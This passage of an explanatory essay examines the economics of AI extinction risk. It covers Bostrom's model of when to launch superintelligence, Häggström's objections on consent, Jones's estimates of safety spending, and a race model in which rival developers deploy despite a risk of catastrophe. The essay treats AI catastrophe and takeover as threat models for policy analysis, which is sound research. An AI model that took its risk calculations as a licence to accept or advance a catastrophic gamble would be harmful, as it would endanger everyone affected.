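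Other assumptions change these waits moderately. In the example with a 50% risk and 10% progress, discounting at 3% lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shortens to 6.7 years. Then adding a γ of 0.26 lengthens it to 8.4.

Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can study the system itself. Under that assumption, the best policy in his model is often to pause for months or a few years before full deployment, and in some cases to get the system ready sooner. But he warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for example by shifting development to less careful groups.

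### The dispute with Häggström

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper for counting only people alive today. Häggström, a mathematician who names Bostrom as a major influence on his views of AI, calls the paper's stated limits "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless policy while still publishing the case for it.

Bostrom replied to other readers with similar objections in the online discussion of the paper. He wrote that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth working out. He added that governments, too, put little weight on people who might live in future millennia. He also said it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable," since the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise.

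Even modest concern for future people changes the answer a lot. One reader in that discussion suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In the example with a 50% risk and 10% progress, they could then wait about 19.5 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the extinction risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Häggström's second complaint is that the model ignores what people want. He predicts that the average person, offered life to the age of 1,000, wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He cites no survey, but the prediction is a useful test of the model. For someone with 40 years left, refusing that offer would require a γ over years of life of about 0.997, compared with the 0.26 from health economics. If his prediction is right, people either are far more averse to losing years than the health studies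 suggest or care about much more than their own years.

Bostrom agreed that people have wider preferences. He replied that concern for one's children favors a later launch, while concern for one's parents favors an earlier one. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which the paper leaves for possible future work.

Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks building superintelligence should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The paper compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. When a reader complained that this patient had no say, Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that one can analyze the tradeoffs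 without settling who should decide. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life. Whoever launches superintelligence also risks the lives of people who would have refused, and a higher average life expectancy doesn't show that anyone is entitled to do that.

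## What society should pay to reduce the risk, and whose attitude counts

The break-even risk helps society decide whether to take the AI gamble. If society is going to take it anyway, it must decide how much to spend on making the gamble safer. That depends on willingness to pay, which is the most people could give up for certain in exchange for a lower risk without being worse off.

Take Jones's utility function at γ = 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption set to 1. Living with an extinction risk p gives an expected utility of 6(1 − p). People could remove the risk by giving up a share w of their consumption for good, and the largest share worth giving up solves

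7 − 1/(1 − w) = 6(1 − p), so w = 6p/(1 + 6p)

Removing a 1% risk is worth 5.7% of consumption. Multiplying the risk by v(c), which is 6, gives nearly the same answer, 6%. But removing a 10% risk is worth 37.5% of consumption, well below the 60% that multiplying gives, because each further cut in consumption reduces welfare more than the last.

Willingness to pay is larger than the risk premium because it also includes the average loss. If extinction counts as zero consumption, a 10% risk lowers average consumption from 1 to 0.9. The certainty equivalent is 0.625, so the risk premium is 0.275. Adding the average loss of 0.1 gives a willingness to pay of 0.375.

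People also need far more compensation to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it. In the same example, consumption would have to triple to make up for a new 10% risk, and no increase could make up for a much larger one. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2019) warn that the value of a statistical life applies only to small risks, and expect people to pay much more than that value to avoid certain death. Most people couldn't pay that much, since the value, $10 million, is already about six times what a typical 40-year-old American will consume in the rest of their life, so the warning applies better to the compensation people would need than to what they would pay.

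### Jones's spending estimates

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones first compares AI with Covid-19. The United States lost about 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If AI is at least as dangerous, similar spending might be justified. A calculation using the value of a statistical life gives a similar result. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is at least 5% of GDP a year.

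Neither comparison allows for how much safety the money buys, so Jones adds a model. People spend a share of their income on safety for ten years, and then a single extinction risk arrives:

risk after spending x = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. The baseline sets δ₀ at 1%, φ at one half and γ at 2, and gives no weight to future generations. It also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which Jones describes in later slides as cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

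| Case | Optimal spending, % of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with varying inputs, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

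The percentages in the table look much too high given the paper's inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, but the paper values removing all the removable risk at only 0.6 years of GDP. In dollars, the baseline plan costs about $134,000 per person and cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model credits the spending with ten years' worth of risk reduction but charges people for only one year of lost consumption. With all ten years charged, the first dollar is worth spending only if

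0.69 × φ × δ₀ × 122 > 1

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which appears because spending a year's GDP halves the removable risk. The 122 is the value of a person's remaining life after the ten years, measured in years of consumption. At baseline the left side is 0.42, so the optimal spending is zero. Spending is worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. The optimum is 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and the published 15.8% at a 10% risk. If one future generation is also counted, the optimum at a 1% risk is 4.9%.

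Heavy spending is therefore justified only if the risk is higher than 1%, society has some concern for future people, or safety work is more effective than Jones assumes. A risk above 1% isn't far-fetched. Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, which Jones cites, found a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

The assumed effectiveness is also little more than a guess, and a pessimistic one, since about $31 trillion lowers the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. In slides from May 2026, Jones says that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is easy to justify. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so $100 billion pays for itself if it lowers the extinction risk by one in 34,000. The baseline formula gives a reduction of only about one in 87,000. But the first $100 billion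 would pay for the most promising work, and could easily reduce the risk by more than a formula calibrated to a whole year's GDP predicts.

### Why the sums do not add up across catastrophes

Governments might also pay to prevent catastrophes other than AI, and Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that the sums worth paying can't simply be added. In their simplest example, γ is 2 and each of two catastrophes will halve future consumption unless society prevents it. Preventing either one is worth 40% of consumption, now and later, but preventing both is worth only 60%, because any further sacrifice hurts more once people have given up 40%.

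Suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet society does best by choosing just one. Once society has paid for the first, preventing the second is worth only a third of remaining consumption, which is less than it costs.

Martin and Pindyck then made rough estimates for seven threats, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change, but not AI. At γ = 2, the values of preventing each threat on its own add up to 46% of consumption, while preventing all seven together is worth 34%. At γ = 4, the figures are 91% and 44%. The best set of projects leaves out climate change and earthquakes at γ = 2, but at γ = 4 it includes climate change and leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

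With utility u(c) = 7 − 1/c, removing one of two independent 10% extinction risks is worth 37.5% of consumption, while removing both is worth 53%, less than twice as much. How much to spend on AI safety therefore depends on what society already spends on other dangers.

### Is a shared risk worse?

These calculations add up what each person would pay for their own safety. Jones's planner therefore treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of a random 10% of people, since everyone faces a 10% chance of dying either way.

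Evolutionary theory offers one reason to treat shared risks differently from individual ones. Suppose each person in a population has a 10% chance of dying young in every generation, and survivors have just enough children to make up for the average loss. If the deaths are independent, a large population stays roughly constant. If instead each generation has a 10% chance of everyone dying young together, the population has only a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 generations, even though its average size across all possible outcomes is the same. Natural selection could therefore favor people who dislike shared risks more than individual ones, as the economist Arthur Robson argued in 2001.

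Later work complicates this. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, find that the effect of shared risk depends on its type and on people's ages, and that shared fluctuations in births at young ages can even speed up population growth. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, find that a population grows at nearly its maximum rate if its members' values of γ for shared risks are spread evenly between 0 and 2. In any case, how attitudes evolved doesn't determine which attitude a planner should adopt.

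Concern for descendants is a better reason. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare a yearly individual death rate m with a yearly extinction risk M. A selfish person weights next year by (1 − M)(1 − m), so the two risks matter equally. In a population of constant size, someone who cares about their whole family line weights next year by 1 − M. The death rate drops out because births replace the people who die, which they can't do after extinction.

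Jones's planner counts future generations but still treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. In the model, each survivor has the same number of children whatever happens, so killing a tenth of the population makes every later generation a tenth smaller. Real populations might recover. The deaths would then reduce the total number of future people by much less than a tenth, while a 10% chance of extinction would still reduce the expected number by a tenth.

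The case for treating the risks alike is strongest when people care only about their own lives. The planner from the earlier Epstein–Zin example, with a risk aversion of 0.5 toward total utility, would accept the certain death of up to 19% of people to avoid a 10% chance of extinction. That choice is meant to benefit people, but it could raise each person's chance of dying from 10% to 19%. If people would agree to it, they must care about humanity's survival for some reason beyond their own survival. It is clearer to include that reason in the value of what extinction destroys than to raise γ to account for it.

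Growiec and Prettner also argue that acknowledging extinction risk weakens the incentive to prevent it. People who expect the world to end discount the future more, so they invest less in anything that brings benefits later. This is plausible for investments in general, but Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the extinction risk itself, and most of the measures relevant here are of that kind. If a planner discounts at 2% and welfare per year is constant, removing a 0.1% yearly extinction risk raises total welfare by 5%, and removing a 1% risk raises it by 50%.

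### Rich and poor

When γ is 1 or more, the break-even risk depends on the level of consumption as well as on γ, because v(c) rises with consumption. Jones points out that poorer people should then be more willing to gamble their lives for higher living standards. They gain more from extra consumption and, by this measure, have less to lose. The table gives the break-even risk for an immediate tenfold rise in consumption.

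| Yearly consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 30% | 26% |
| $40,000 | 28% | 13% |
| $80,000 | 26% | 6.5% |
| $200,000 | 23% | 2.6% |

At γ = 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year should accept ten times the risk that someone who consumes $200,000 should. With log utility, the two should accept nearly the same risk.

The evidence doesn't support such a steep pattern. At γ = 2, Jones's formula implies that the value of a statistical life rises by about 2.2% when consumption rises by 1%. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates of only 0.5% to 0.6% for a 1% rise in income, and note that Louis Kaplow found such low figures inconsistent with a γ above 1. If these estimates are right, the pattern would reverse, and a year of life would be worth fewer years of consumption to the rich than to the poor.

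The table also assumes that everyone's consumption rises tenfold. If most of the gains go to people who own AI companies, poor people take the same extinction risk for a much smaller benefit. A high break-even risk among poor people therefore supports the gamble only if they share in the gains.

One could also ask people directly what extinction risk they would accept. Jones and Bostrom instead assume an attitude to risk or infer one from other choices. Surveys like Grace's don't measure this, because respondents estimate how likely extinction is, and someone who thinks it 10% likely may be unwilling to accept any risk. A useful survey would have to specify the benefits, especially any gain in lifespan, since that can greatly change the break-even risk.

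### When developers decide

A few companies may take the gamble for everyone, without the majority consent that Häggström demands. Jones suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse, which would put them closer to the planner with log utility who accepts a 33% risk. A single remark by Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, is weak evidence of his own γ. According to a SIEPR article, he told a conference in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

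A stronger reason for concern is that one willing developer is enough to launch a dangerous system. Suppose five developers can each launch one, and γ is spread evenly between 0 and 2, as in Heller and Nehama's theory. The chance that at least one of them has a γ below 0.5 is 76%. At γ = 0.5, the break-even risk for a tenfold rise in consumption is 42%, compared with 13% at γ = 2.

Competition can produce the same result even if no developer likes the gamble. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two risk-neutral rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Deployment is safe with probability π and otherwise costs each rival D. The first to deploy pays I and, if all goes well, wins a prize V. In the simplest case the other gets nothing:

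payoff from leading = πV − (1 − π)D − I

payoff from following = −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Leading is better for the rival whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

Suppose the chance of safety is 90%, I is 1 and D is 100. Each rival prefers leading to following if the prize is above 1.1, but leading has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 12.2. For any prize in between, both rivals race even though each has a negative expected payoff. Tan calls this range the "suicide region." A planner who adds up both rivals' payoffs would require a prize of at least 23.3, and one who also counted everyone else's losses would require far more.

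A high γ wouldn't stop this race. The catastrophe is equally bad for the leader and the follower, so its utility cancels too. The result depends on the assumption that if one rival holds back, the other deploys at once and just as dangerously. If holding back meant nobody deployed, each rival would compare leading with a payoff of zero, and D would matter again. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the rivals choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

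Developers' confidence in their own safety work makes the race worse. If a developer puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 90% and its rival's at 88%, then with the same numbers it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Gilson quotes Jones describing similar reasoning inside AI labs, where each lab thinks that slowing down would change nothing and that it may be safer than the others.

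Tan proposes two remedies. A regulator could make developers post a large sum in advance, which they would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate. The sum would have to be 2D to match the planner's choice. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this if D is the cost of a global catastrophe, though a smaller sum would still discourage some launches. The rivals could also agree to share the prize. In the example above, the loser would have to receive about 48% of it, which would leave almost no extra reward for being first.
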